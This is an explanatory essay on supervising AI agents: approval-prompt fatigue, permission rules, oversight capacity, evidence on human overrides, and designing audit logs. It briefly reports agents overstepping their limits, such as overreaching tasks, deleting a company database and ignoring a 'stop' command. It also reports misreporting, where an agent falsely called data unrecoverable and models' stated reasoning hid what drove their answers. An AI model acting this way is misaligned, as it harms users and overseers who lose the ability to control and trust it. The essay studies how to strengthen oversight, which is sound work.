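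The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions for later. The 35 people in this group faced 245 cases of overreach. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and the other 199 prompted the user for approval. Participants approved 133 of those, so they had personally approved most of the 148 cases that went ahead.

Choosing "ask" was often reasonable because the categories were broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport. This breadth doesn't explain the choices about private information, where every action in the simulated day was overreach. In that category, 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 then let the assistant read their private messages. However, participants couldn't have known in advance that the category would contain nothing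 they needed.

It is less clear why people in this group approved so many of the prompts they saw. This may be partly because the most cautious participants had chosen "never" and so didn't see some prompts. But even counting the automatic blocks, 60% of overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who decided every case. Perhaps writing rules made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test that.

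The experiment also counts an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, whether or not the participant minded. Some participants might have wanted the $12 travel insurance, and in the group that saw every action, 30 of 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. The session involved no real money or messages and took about 11 minutes. The rule-writing group also included people recruited later to increase its size, though the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among participants assigned at random.

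The results from the automated-review group suggest that a better filter may not solve the problem. The model referred every case of overreach, and seven of the ten prompts people saw were about overreach, but they still approved nearly half of those seven.

Professional developers seem to write rules that are too permissive. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, and an agent can write a Python program to do almost anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

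Narrower rules might avoid both problems. Yan suggests that software could detect when someone repeatedly approves messages to the same person, then offer a rule covering only that recipient. But Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If a user has approved 30 messages without reading them, a rule based on those approvals would let the software keep sending messages she hasn't read, without asking. The software should at least show her examples of what the rule would allow and ask her to confirm the rule.

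### How many prompts a person can handle

If each prompt uses up some attention, asking more often can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. A guard program gives each action a risk score and refers those above a threshold to a human reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous action depends on how many prompts she has already seen:

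reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (prompts so far − capacity)

The reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity. After that, her reliability falls by two percentage points with each prompt until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th prompt and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which needed human approval or should never have run. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best threshold referred 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when referring everything. With a capacity of 50, the best threshold referred 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when referring everything.

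These percentages depend on Turan's assumptions. The reviewer starts out perfect, never recovers by taking a break, and tires at a rate that Turan chose rather than measured. About two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, far more than in normal use, and one person decided which ones counted as dangerous. Turan acknowledges this and presents the result as a reason to study real reviewers. The testers in Anthropic's study did get worse as prompts accumulated, but they started at about 17%, not 100%.

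A simpler calculation can use the testers' rates instead. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, two of them harmful, and the harmful ones are equally likely to come at any point. If the agent asks about all 200, and the user detects 17% of harm in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, the expected number of harmful actions she catches is

2 × (50 × 0.17 + 150 × 0.05) ÷ 200 = 0.16

Now suppose a filter refers only ten actions to her, and that it finds 90% of the harmful ones. On average, 1.8 of the ten are harmful. She is still fresh, so she detects 17% of them:

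1.8 × 0.17 = 0.31

With the filter, she answers 190 fewer prompts and catches nearly twice as many harmful actions. But on average about 1.7 of the two harmful actions still go ahead, because the filter misses 0.2 of them and she approves 1.5.

If the filter blocked those ten actions instead of asking about them, it would stop 1.8 harmful actions, but also about eight harmless ones. The eight mistaken blocks do little harm if the agent can find another way to do the job, as Claude Code often can. But if each one causes a missed payment, they may do more harm than the filter prevents.

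Filtering helps a reviewer catch more harmful actions only if her improved attention makes up for the ones she never sees. A reviewer who detected 80% of harmful actions, however many prompts she had seen, would catch 1.6 by reviewing everything and only 1.44 with the filter. The filter probably helps most people reviewing 200 routine actions, but an engineer reviewing five changes to a hospital's drug database may do better without it.

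### What the prompt shows

The low detection rate is the main reason for the poor result in this calculation, and the prompts may be partly responsible for it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, including accidents and weaknesses that people had found. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, users had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt didn't tell them what they needed to know.

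Approval prompts usually show the command an agent wants to run, not what the command will do to the user's files. For example, an agent might ask to run a program called "setup.py". The request looks routine, but the program could delete a folder or copy a password, and the user can't tell without reading the code. Public reports can't show how often this happens, because people rarely post about prompts that worked.

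An approval prompt can also describe an action accurately but leave out the earlier steps that make it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send her auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". She has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent has copied the raw invoice data into the file.

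In one study of four kinds of approval prompt, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions. People who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. The fourth prompt combined the same facts as the third into a statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. People who saw it approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests.

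Most of the improvement therefore came from giving people the relevant facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people in each group, the data are also compatible with no difference. People who saw more information also approved slightly fewer safe requests, 85.8% with the fourth prompt against 91.7% with the first.

Half the requests in this study were unsafe, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Their rates aren't comparable with those of Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. If a reviewer could block 76% of the harmful actions that reached her, as people did with the fourth prompt, the filter in the earlier calculation would let her catch about 1.4 of the two harmful actions instead of 0.31. That is probably optimistic for someone who rarely sees harmful actions.

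Better prompts also take longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the statement of the consequence, so 200 of the longer prompts would take nearly two hours, while ten would take less than six minutes. Informative prompts are therefore practical only if the system asks fewer questions.

Another approach is to let the agent work first and ask later. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until she accepts them. She can see which files the agent changed, added or deleted, and she makes one decision at the end instead of dozens along the way. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. The method can't undo a leak once an agent has read a password, so the system still asks for approval before an agent opens sensitive files.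 It also covers only files, not emails or payments.

### What experienced users do

People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

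Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something needs correcting. That is plausible, but the pattern doesn't show that experienced users catch more harm. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of the change may also occur because people who dislike giving an agent freedom stop using the product before their 750th session. Watching also doesn't help when an action is as quick as the deletion of PocketOS's database.

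### When a person should still decide

The case for human approval is strongest when a mistake would do serious harm and the person deciding has the time and knowledge to check. Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when those actions involve high-stakes changes to production systems, which real customers depend on. In its earlier account of auto mode, Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The testers' 13.6% figure comes from people clicking through routine prompts in a test environment, so it doesn't show what a pharmacist would do when asked to confirm one unusual dose.

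Human approval also matters when the right answer depends on what the user wants. No classifier can work out from a command whether a user would rather pay $12 for travel insurance or take the risk. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent is allowed to do from what its user intended. A developer might allow an agent to delete files in general but not want it to delete these particular files today. They also recommend letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. Otherwise, a user who refuses a deletion may soon be asked to approve a different command that deletes the same files.

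Hossain and colleagues suggest that an automated check should block clear violations of the user's instructions, and that a person should decide when there isn't enough evidence to tell whether an action violates them. The approval prompt should state what evidence is missing, so that the person knows what to look for.

Finally, some decisions need a person who can answer for them. If an agency stops someone's benefits, the claimant should be able to ask an official for the reasons and have the official reconsider. An automated check may make fewer mistakes, but it can't answer to the claimant. An official who approves 200 actions a day probably can't explain any one of those decisions either. Mitchell and colleagues argue that organisations that use agents should protect their reviewers' attention, for example by rotating staff and training them to recognise fatigue. An agency that wants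 its officials to make these decisions also has to give them few enough cases to read each one properly.

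## Checking whether overrides earn trust and improve results

The claim that the option to override makes people more willing to use a system is separate from the claim that their overrides improve its results. Even an official with time to read every case can overrule a program that was right. A benefits office might accept a new program only because its officials can correct it, and then find that their corrections add more errors than they remove.

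### Willingness to use an algorithm people can change

The best-known evidence on willingness comes from forecasting. Statistical formulas have long predicted better than people do, in fields from medical diagnosis to prisoners' reoffending. Yet people often abandon a formula after seeing it make mistakes, even if they recognise that it does better than a person on average. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would be less averse to a formula if they could change its forecasts.

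In their first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same facts, and the researchers told participants that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to $5. Most participants had to choose at the start between the model's forecasts and their own. When they couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

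A second experiment, with 816 online participants, varied how much people could adjust the model's forecasts. Among those who couldn't change them, 47% chose the model. That rose to 71% among those who could move each forecast by up to 5 or 10 percentiles, and 68% among those who could move it by up to 2. A 2-percentile adjustment can't do much to correct an average error of 17.5 percentiles, so people seem to have wanted some control and to have cared little whether it was enough to fix the mistakes.

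In both experiments, people who could modify the model also made more accurate forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the improvement to more people using the model, rather than to the quality of the modifications. They cite several older studies in which people's adjustments often made a formula's forecasts worse.

Some invented figures show how both things can happen. Suppose the model is off by 17.5 percentiles, people's own forecasts are off by 25, and the model's forecasts are off by 18.5 once people have adjusted them. If 32% of people use the fixed model and the rest rely on themselves, the average error is

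0.32 × 17.5 + 0.68 × 25 = 22.6

If 76% use the adjustable model, it is

0.76 × 18.5 + 0.24 × 25 = 20.1

The group does better even though the adjustments did harm on average. An employer who could get everyone to use the fixed model would do better still, at 17.5. This argument for an override depends on it getting more people to use the model, so it is weaker where people have no choice about using the system.

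In a third experiment, 818 people used the model and then learned how well they had done. Those who had been free to adjust its forecasts were afterwards more satisfied, thought more highly of the model, and were more likely to choose an algorithm for the next round, although every group had used the same model. In a supplementary study, people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them, although that participant had no expertise. The option to modify advice apparently makes its source more attractive whether or not the advice is good, so it can raise trust without making that trust more warranted.

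The participants were mostly students and paid online workers with a few dollars at stake and no responsibility for the outcome. A doctor who is responsible for a patient may need more than 2 percentiles of control. Dietvorst and colleagues replicated their main result with a different forecasting task, but this was not an independent replication.

### Controls that do nothing

If people value control for its own sake, they might value a control that doesn't work. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested this in *The illusion of control* (2018). They gave people a Twitter feed with a slider that was supposed to set how popular the displayed posts were. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had the slider, even when it put the posts in random order. Some explained how posts that contradicted the setting in fact fit it.

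Researchers call such a control a *placebo*, after the sugar pills used in drug trials. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, found a much weaker effect. In the experiment, 762 people from a random sample of American households browsed a feed with a working slider, a placebo slider or no slider. The placebo raised satisfaction only slightly. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect.

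The new experiment also tested four explanations for why a slider might make people more satisfied with their feed. People might expect a better feed and then see one, they might enjoy clicking, they might like having a control even if they never touch it, or a random feed might be more interesting. Satisfaction rose only among people who used the slider, which fits the first explanation and counts against the others. This is some reason to doubt that a stop button reassures people who never use it, though a stop button on an agent with access to someone's bank account may reassure people in a way that a slider on a feed doesn't.

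Research on choice suggests the same thing. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Participants might, for example, choose between lottery tickets with the same chance of winning. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it actually improved their chances. People may be less easily fooled by choices that make no difference than psychologists once thought.

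Even a small placebo effect matters to anyone who uses ratings to judge a control. Suppose users rate an agent 5.0 out of 7 without a pause button and 5.6 with one. If a third group has a button that does nothing and rates the agent 5.4, then 0.4 points of the increase came from what users expected and only 0.2 from pausing the agent. Without the third group, the designer might attribute all 0.6 points to pausing and could even approve a button that doesn't work.

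People rarely use a stop control until something goes wrong, so they can trust a broken one for months. Summer Yue had good reason to think that typing "stop" into the chat would stop her email agent. If someone had asked her the day before how much she trusted it, her answer would not have shown whether the command worked.

The test with a dummy button belongs in a simulation. Hsu and colleagues consider placebo controls on social media rarely ethical, and giving users a placebo control over an agent that spends real money would be indefensible.

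Comparing people who like a control with people who don't is a poor way to test whether the control earns trust. Avgousti's master's thesis, *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, put 36 people in simulated driverless cars and found higher trust among those who spoke well of the optional control buttons. But participants who were already comfortable with automation also reported more trust, and that comfort may also have made them like the buttons.

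### When correcting a system lowers people's opinion of it

An override gives the user control but also draws attention to the system's mistakes. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) studied how correcting a system affects people's impression of it. The system's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout, so a change in accuracy could not explain any change in people's impressions.

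In the first of three experiments, 107 people reviewed 90 images in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Some only marked each result right or wrong, while others also had to fix the errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers falsely told half of each group that the system was learning from their feedback.

Those who fixed the boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse over the session. Their estimates of its accuracy and their answers to three questions about trust did not differ reliably from the other group's. According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback lowered trust. An earlier study by the same team did find this, but the new experiment's trust results don't support it. Believing that the system was learning had no detectable effect on any measure.

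The other two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 computing students, used a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. It listed the five words that had most influenced each decision, and some participants could replace them with their own. Being able to do this made no difference to trust or perceived accuracy. Every group came to believe the system was improving, whereas every group in the face experiment had come to believe the system there was getting worse.

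Honeycutt and colleagues think the results differed because some corrections were more subjective than others. A box that misses a face is plainly wrong, so correcting it is a chore that reminds the user of the system's failures. Choosing the most relevant words is a matter of opinion, so it feels more like teaching the system one's own judgment. The forecasting experiments may fit this explanation too, since nobody adjusting a student's predicted rank could see whether the original was wrong. The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers never varied subjectivity within one experiment. The text system also explained its decisions and the face system didn't, which could equally account for the difference.

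Designers may find it more useful to know that opinions shifted in both directions while accuracy did not change. A company that asks users whether its agent is improving could get a confident yes or a confident no from people using the same agent.

### Trust and readiness among Tesla drivers

The interviews with Tesla users are valuable despite their limits because drivers can lose a great deal by trusting the wrong system, while laboratory participants lose very little. Suryana and colleagues counted remarks about braking, accelerating, changing lanes and staying in lane. When the car did what its driver expected, 41 remarks described feeling safe and none described feeling unsafe. When it didn't, 37 described feeling unsafe, but 13 still described feeling safe.

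Drivers had different reasons for those 13 remarks. Some felt safe because they could take over, while others assumed that the car knew better than they did. One driver who frequently took over when uncertain felt more comfortable the more they drove. Another, however, concluded that they could rely only on themselves because they had to assess every situation.

The counts are rough. A program searched the transcripts for a driving word such as "brake" followed within 20 words by one such as "safe" or "trust", and the researchers then classified the matches by hand. The search would have missed anyone who expressed the same thought in other words.

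*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) is a second analysis of these interviews, focused on whether drivers were in a position to override the car. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average and included direct questions about drivers' hands, attention and readiness to act. Tesla's instructions required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over at any time. Thirty-nine people described keeping both hands on the wheel, and 13 described keeping one hand on it.

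How ready 28 drivers were to take over depended on which Tesla system they were using. They tended to be on guard with "Full Self-Driving" Beta, which was new and made odd mistakes, and more relaxed with the established Autopilot. One driver, who trusted Autopilot more, said they were "typically less prepared because I'm more relaxed" when using it. Another would rest their hands under the wheel on a clear motorway and jiggle it when the car prompted them. Some drivers instead said automation freed them to watch the mirrors and the road further ahead.

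These accounts suggest that an override could help build trust that later makes the override less effective. A driver trusts the car partly because she can take over. As months pass without trouble, she trusts it more and watches it less, so she would take longer to notice a problem and respond.

The interviews can't show how often this happens. The drivers were volunteers and may exaggerate how attentive they are, and Tesla had chosen the Beta users partly based on their safety scores. Data from the cars on how quickly the same people responded would be much stronger evidence.

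### Calculating what overrides add

The second claim, that overrides improve results, doesn't depend on how anyone feels. If each case has a right answer, the effect is

change in accuracy = (errors corrected − correct outputs spoiled) ÷ all cases

Suppose a program decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 900 right. Officials override 80 of its decisions, correcting 30 errors and introducing 50 new ones.

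| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Official accepts | 850 | 70 |
| Official overrides | 50 | 30 |

The change is (30 − 50) ÷ 1,000, or −2 percentage points, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88%.

These officials found 30 of the program's errors in 80 overrides, nearly four times the 8 or so they would have found by picking decisions at random. Their overrides still made the results worse, because overrides of yes-or-no decisions improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

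Improving accuracy through overrides becomes harder as the system gets better. If the program were right 98% of the time, it would make 20 errors in 1,000 cases. Officials who overrode 80 decisions would reduce accuracy even if they caught every error, because they would introduce 60 new mistakes while correcting 20.

The override rate, the share of decisions that people override, is 8% in this example. Managers like this figure because they can get it from any log. But an 8% override rate is compatible with 98% accuracy, if all 80 overrides correct errors, and with 82%, if all 80 replace correct decisions with wrong ones. A rate near zero could mean that the system is excellent, that nobody is checking, as with the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, or that staff expect to get into trouble for disagreeing with the system.

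Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Wrongly stopping a claimant's payments might do five times as much harm as wrongly continuing them. If the officials' 30 corrections all restore payments, and their 50 mistakes all continue payments that should have stopped, the overrides prevent 150 units of harm and cause 50, so they are worth having even though they reduce accuracy. An organisation should set these weights before it looks at the results, or it will be tempted to choose ones that justify what it already does.

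### Overridden medication alerts

Hospitals have unusually good records of overrides because prescribing software warns doctors about possible problems and logs their responses. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Karen Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 outpatient alerts. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of them, and the researchers classified about 53% of the overrides as appropriate.

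Prescribers overrode warnings about patients' allergies and warnings about poor kidney function at nearly the same rate, 77.4% and 78.0%. The researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have treated the two alerts alike, when it needed to show fewer allergy warnings and find out why doctors were dismissing kidney warnings they should have followed.

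Reviewing whether overrides were appropriate doesn't measure harm, because many patients who receive a slightly wrong dose come to no harm. Reviewers working from a chart also may not know what the doctor knew, and the prescribing systems are more than a decade old. But the review separates good overrides from bad ones, which a count can't do.

### Child-welfare screeners and faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect decide which ones to investigate. A program shows them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault caused it to miscalculate some scores, and the staff didn't know.

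*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) used this accident to compare the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Staff changed their decisions when the tool was introduced, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

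This is good evidence that people can catch a machine's errors in real work without being warned to look. The staff could check the score against the call they had heard and the family's history, which they could look up. The fault was also in the program's inputs, and a person with her own access to the facts is well placed to notice that. However, the study used the correctly calculated score as its standard, and that score is still only an estimate, so the study can't establish that the staff's decisions were better for the children.

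### Outcomes that nobody sees

Filling in the table of right and wrong decisions requires knowing which decisions were right, and an override often prevents anyone from finding out. If a program recommends releasing a defendant before trial and the judge detains him, nobody can observe whether he would have returned to court. Similarly, if a user stops her agent from sending an email, nobody can observe what would have happened had it been sent. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, because outcomes are available only for cases decided in a particular way.

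Ignoring the missing cases gives a misleading answer. A judge who detains everyone she has doubts about will have an excellent record among the people she releases, no matter how many of those she detained would have caused no trouble.

Comparing judges can help if the court assigns cases roughly at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of people. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants, and 5 of those released miss their court date. A lenient judge releases 90 of every 100, and 9 miss theirs. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would and 20 more, those 20 account for the 4 extra missed dates. If the program had recommended releasing all 20, the strict judge's overrides prevented 4 missed dates and detained 16 people who would have turned up.

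In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang developed a more sophisticated method for this problem and applied it to American bail decisions. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic but uninformative events.

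Accuracy here means correctly predicting misconduct before trial. A judge who releases a risky defendant because he has children to care for may have a different aim, but her decision would still count as a mistake. Such aims apply only to some overrides, though, and seem unlikely to explain results so close to chance.

The screeners did well against a malfunctioning program, whereas the judges were mostly competing with one that worked, so their results conflict less than they first appear to. In both cases, the people who improved on the program seem to have had information it lacked. A reviewer who sees only the same facts as the program can contribute much less.

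### What to measure in a trial

A trial of an override should start with two rates, both of which can be calculated from the table of benefit claims. *Reliance when the system is right* is the share of correct outputs that people accept, which is 850 of 900, or 94%. *Reliance when the system is wrong* is the share of errors that they accept, which is 70 of 100, or 70%. People who can't tell correct outputs from errors will accept both at the same rate. A wide gap between the rates means that they can, but as the officials showed, it doesn't guarantee better results.

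The trial therefore also has to compare results with and without the override. The cleanest way is to assign cases at random, either to the system alone or to the system with a person who can override it. A third group, in which people decide without the system, helps to explain the result. If officials alone would get 80% right, then 88% with the override is a great improvement on the old office but still worse than the system alone.

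Seeing the system's answer changes people's judgement. In the first forecasting experiment, people who saw the model's forecast before making their own, and could depart from it freely, ended up about 8 percentiles away from it on average, compared with about 19 for people who never saw it. This improved their forecasts because the model was better than they were, but a system's answer will also influence people when it is wrong. Asking people to record their own decision before they see the system's, at least in a sample of cases, shows how strong this influence is.

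Reliable systems are hard to test because they make so few mistakes. If a system errs in 2% of cases, 1,000 cases will contain about 20 errors. If people accept 10 of those, the true rate at which they accept errors could plausibly be from about 28% to 72%. Estimating it to within 5 percentage points would take nearly 400 errors, or about 19,000 cases. Researchers can insert errors instead, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. The inserted errors should be rare, so that people are no more alert than they would be at work.

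When an override prevents anyone from seeing what the program's action would have led to, the trial needs another way to judge which decision was right. Specialists can review a random sample of cases without knowing what the program recommended or what the person decided. If the actions are low-risk and easy to reverse, such as filing newsletters, the organisation can let a random few of the overridden ones go ahead and record the results, though this would not be safe for drug doses.

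Trust questionnaires are still useful, because people who dislike a system may stop using it. They are most informative when read alongside the reliance figures, which show whether a control that raises trust also helps people catch errors.

When overrides do harm, an organisation can remove them, but it can instead limit how far people may change an output, as the forecasting experiments did, or keep the override only for the kinds of case where people do well. It can also study its best reviewers, as the bail research did, and give the others the information those reviewers use. An emergency stop needs a separate test, because a trial of 1,000 ordinary cases may not contain a single emergency, so its average result is almost no evidence of whether a person could halt the system in one.

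## Designing a usage log that can serve as evidence

Researchers could judge doctors' overrides of medication alerts because the prescribing software had stored each alert and the doctor's response. An investigator needs the same kind of record after an incident, but for a single case in which people may disagree about what happened. The log has to answer six questions:

- What did someone ask the system to do?
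- What did the system do?
- Under whose authority did it act?
- What did the person approving the action see?
- What did that person decide, and when?
- What changed in the world as a result?

Developers tend to log what helps them fix faults, and those records are mostly useful for answering the second question. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what an agent's records must contain, notes that existing tools often omit approvals, retries and hand-overs between agents.

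### The record of one payment

Suppose a small publisher uses an agent to pay its bills. The office manager asks it to pay Harlow Print, but the supplier list also contains Harlow Paint, a firm that once decorated the office. The agent picks the wrong one, the finance officer approves the payment, and £4,800 goes to the decorators. A good log would contain these entries:

| Time | Entry | What an investigator can't establish without it |
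|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Office manager's request: "Pay Harlow Print £4,800 for invoice 3316", with the invoice attached (account ending 2207) | Whether the agent got a correct instruction wrong or followed a wrong one |
| 09:14:31 | Search for "Harlow", which found payee 18 (Harlow Print) and payee 81 (Harlow Paint) | Whether the agent chose the wrong supplier or the list offered only that one |
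| 09:15:10 | Approval screen as displayed: "Pay Harlow P… £4,800.00" | Whether the finance officer could have noticed the mistake |
| 09:15:16 | Finance officer, logged in to her own account, pressed "approve" | Who accepted the payment, and how long she took |
| 09:15:17 | Call to the bank: pay £4,800.00 to payee 81. Permission used: listed suppliers, up to £5,000, with approval | What the agent sent, and which rule allowed it |
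| 09:15:19 | Bank's response: payment accepted, account ending 9053 | Whether the bank accepted the payment, and for which account |
| 09:15:20 | Agent's message to the office manager: "I've paid Harlow Print" | Why nobody looked into the payment that morning |
| 14:52:40 | Request to recall the payment, and the bank's response that the recipient must agree | Whether anyone tried to recover the money, and how quickly |
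| Two days later | Bank's notice that Harlow Paint has not agreed | Whether the attempt worked |

The log has to store what the approval screen displayed, which is easy to leave out. When the finance officer approved a payment to Harlow Paint, the screen cut the name off after the "P", so she couldn't have told the two firms apart. If the log recorded only her approval, she would look careless. Storing the data behind the screen wouldn't be enough, because the full name may have been there. Even a log of what the screen displayed can't show whether she read it in those six seconds.

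The entry for the bank call needs to record the payee number and the permission for the payment, as well as the payment itself. Sharma and Shah (2026), who propose an architecture for agents in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, warn that an audit log may show calls without recording which authority permitted them. The £5,000 limit may also change later, so the log should store the rule as it stood at the time, along with the model and software versions.

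Every entry for a job should carry the same job number. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) recommends linking each action to the request that triggered it. Without that link, an investigator has to match requests, approvals and payments by time, which is risky when the entries come from different computers. If the approval server's clock ran two seconds fast, an approval given at 09:15:16 would be logged at 09:15:18 and appear to come after the payment.

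Yu's design also writes an entry before and after each action, and another if the action fails. If software logs only completed actions and crashes while the bank is processing a payment, the log will have no record that the agent tried to pay anyone.

### Five tests of a log

Nian and colleagues set out five properties that they think a record needs before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict:

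- *Action recoverability* means that the log includes the actions that matter, with enough detail to reconstruct them. An entry that omits the payee number covers the payment but doesn't make it recoverable.
- *Lifecycle coverage* means that the log includes the surrounding events, such as retries and approvals. If a policy check had blocked the first attempt and the agent had reworded it, the final payment would look very different.
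- *Policy checkability* means that an auditor can work out from the log whether an action followed the rules.
- *Responsibility attribution* means that the log identifies the chain of people and programs behind an action.
- *Evidence integrity* means that an auditor can detect later changes to the log.

They give measures for each property. For example, if an agent makes ten payments and the log contains nine, the log's action coverage is 90%. If each entry has six of the eight details needed to reconstruct the payment, the log's fidelity is 75%. They don't specify how high these scores should be, which would depend on what the agent does.

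A log may show that an action complied with a policy, show that it broke the policy, or not contain enough information to tell. Suppose the publisher requires that the person who approves a payment isn't the one who requested it. If the log doesn't identify approvers, nobody can use it to check that rule for any payment, however many entries it has.

The framework covers only rules that a program can check. The payment to Harlow Paint would satisfy all the publisher's rules, since it went to a listed supplier, was under £5,000 and had another person's approval. An auditor could correctly conclude that the agent complied, even though it paid the wrong firm. Somebody has to compare the payment with the request to find that mistake.

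Nian and colleagues compared existing research and tools against their five properties and found none that covered all five. They also scanned the code of six prominent open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 64% of which involved tools that accepted unchecked input from the model. They infer that projects with such basic flaws are unlikely to keep trustworthy records. This inference is plausible, but the scan didn't measure the logs.

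### Stated reasons and reports of success

Many agents also write explanations of what they are doing. Suppose the payment agent wrote, "I matched the payee to the account number on the invoice," but the log contains a search of the supplier list and no entry for opening the invoice, and the account numbers differ. If the log is complete, the explanation is false.

A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and the explanation may not reflect what led to the action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When the models changed their answers to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an investigator can't assume that the reasons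 in a log are complete.

A recorded call is stronger evidence than the agent's stated reasons because it is the message the software sent, and the bank should have its own copy. The stated reasons are still worth keeping as leads. If the agent had written before the payment that it wasn't sure which Harlow to pay, the developer would want to know why it hadn't asked. An explanation the agent writes after someone complains is less useful, because the complaint may influence what it writes.

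The agent's report that it had paid Harlow Print also needs checking. The bank's "accepted" status may mean only that the payment is queued. A separate program with read-only access could fetch the bank statement that evening and compare each payment with its invoice. It would find that the money went to the account ending 9053, although the invoice gave one ending 2207. This check shouldn't depend on the agent, because an agent's report can be wrong, as when Replit's agent told a user that his data was unrecoverable when it wasn't.

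Sometimes the agent doesn't know whether an action succeeded. For example, if a bank doesn't respond to a payment request within 30 seconds, the payment may or may not have gone through. The log should record the result as unknown until the bank confirms what happened. If the agent records a failure and tries again, it may pay twice. Many payment services prevent this by letting the caller attach a unique number to each request. If the same number arrives again, the service returns the earlier result without making another payment.

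### Detecting changes to the log

Anyone who relies on these entries needs to know that nobody has changed them since they were written. The first precaution is *append-only* storage, which lets the software add entries but not edit or delete them. The log, like permission settings, should be kept where the agent can't edit it. But someone still administers the storage, and that person may work for the company that made a mistake the log records.

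*Hash chaining* helps outsiders detect changes that an administrator makes. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short code of fixed length. With a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256, changing one character produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. Each record's hash depends on its own contents and on the previous hash:

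h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

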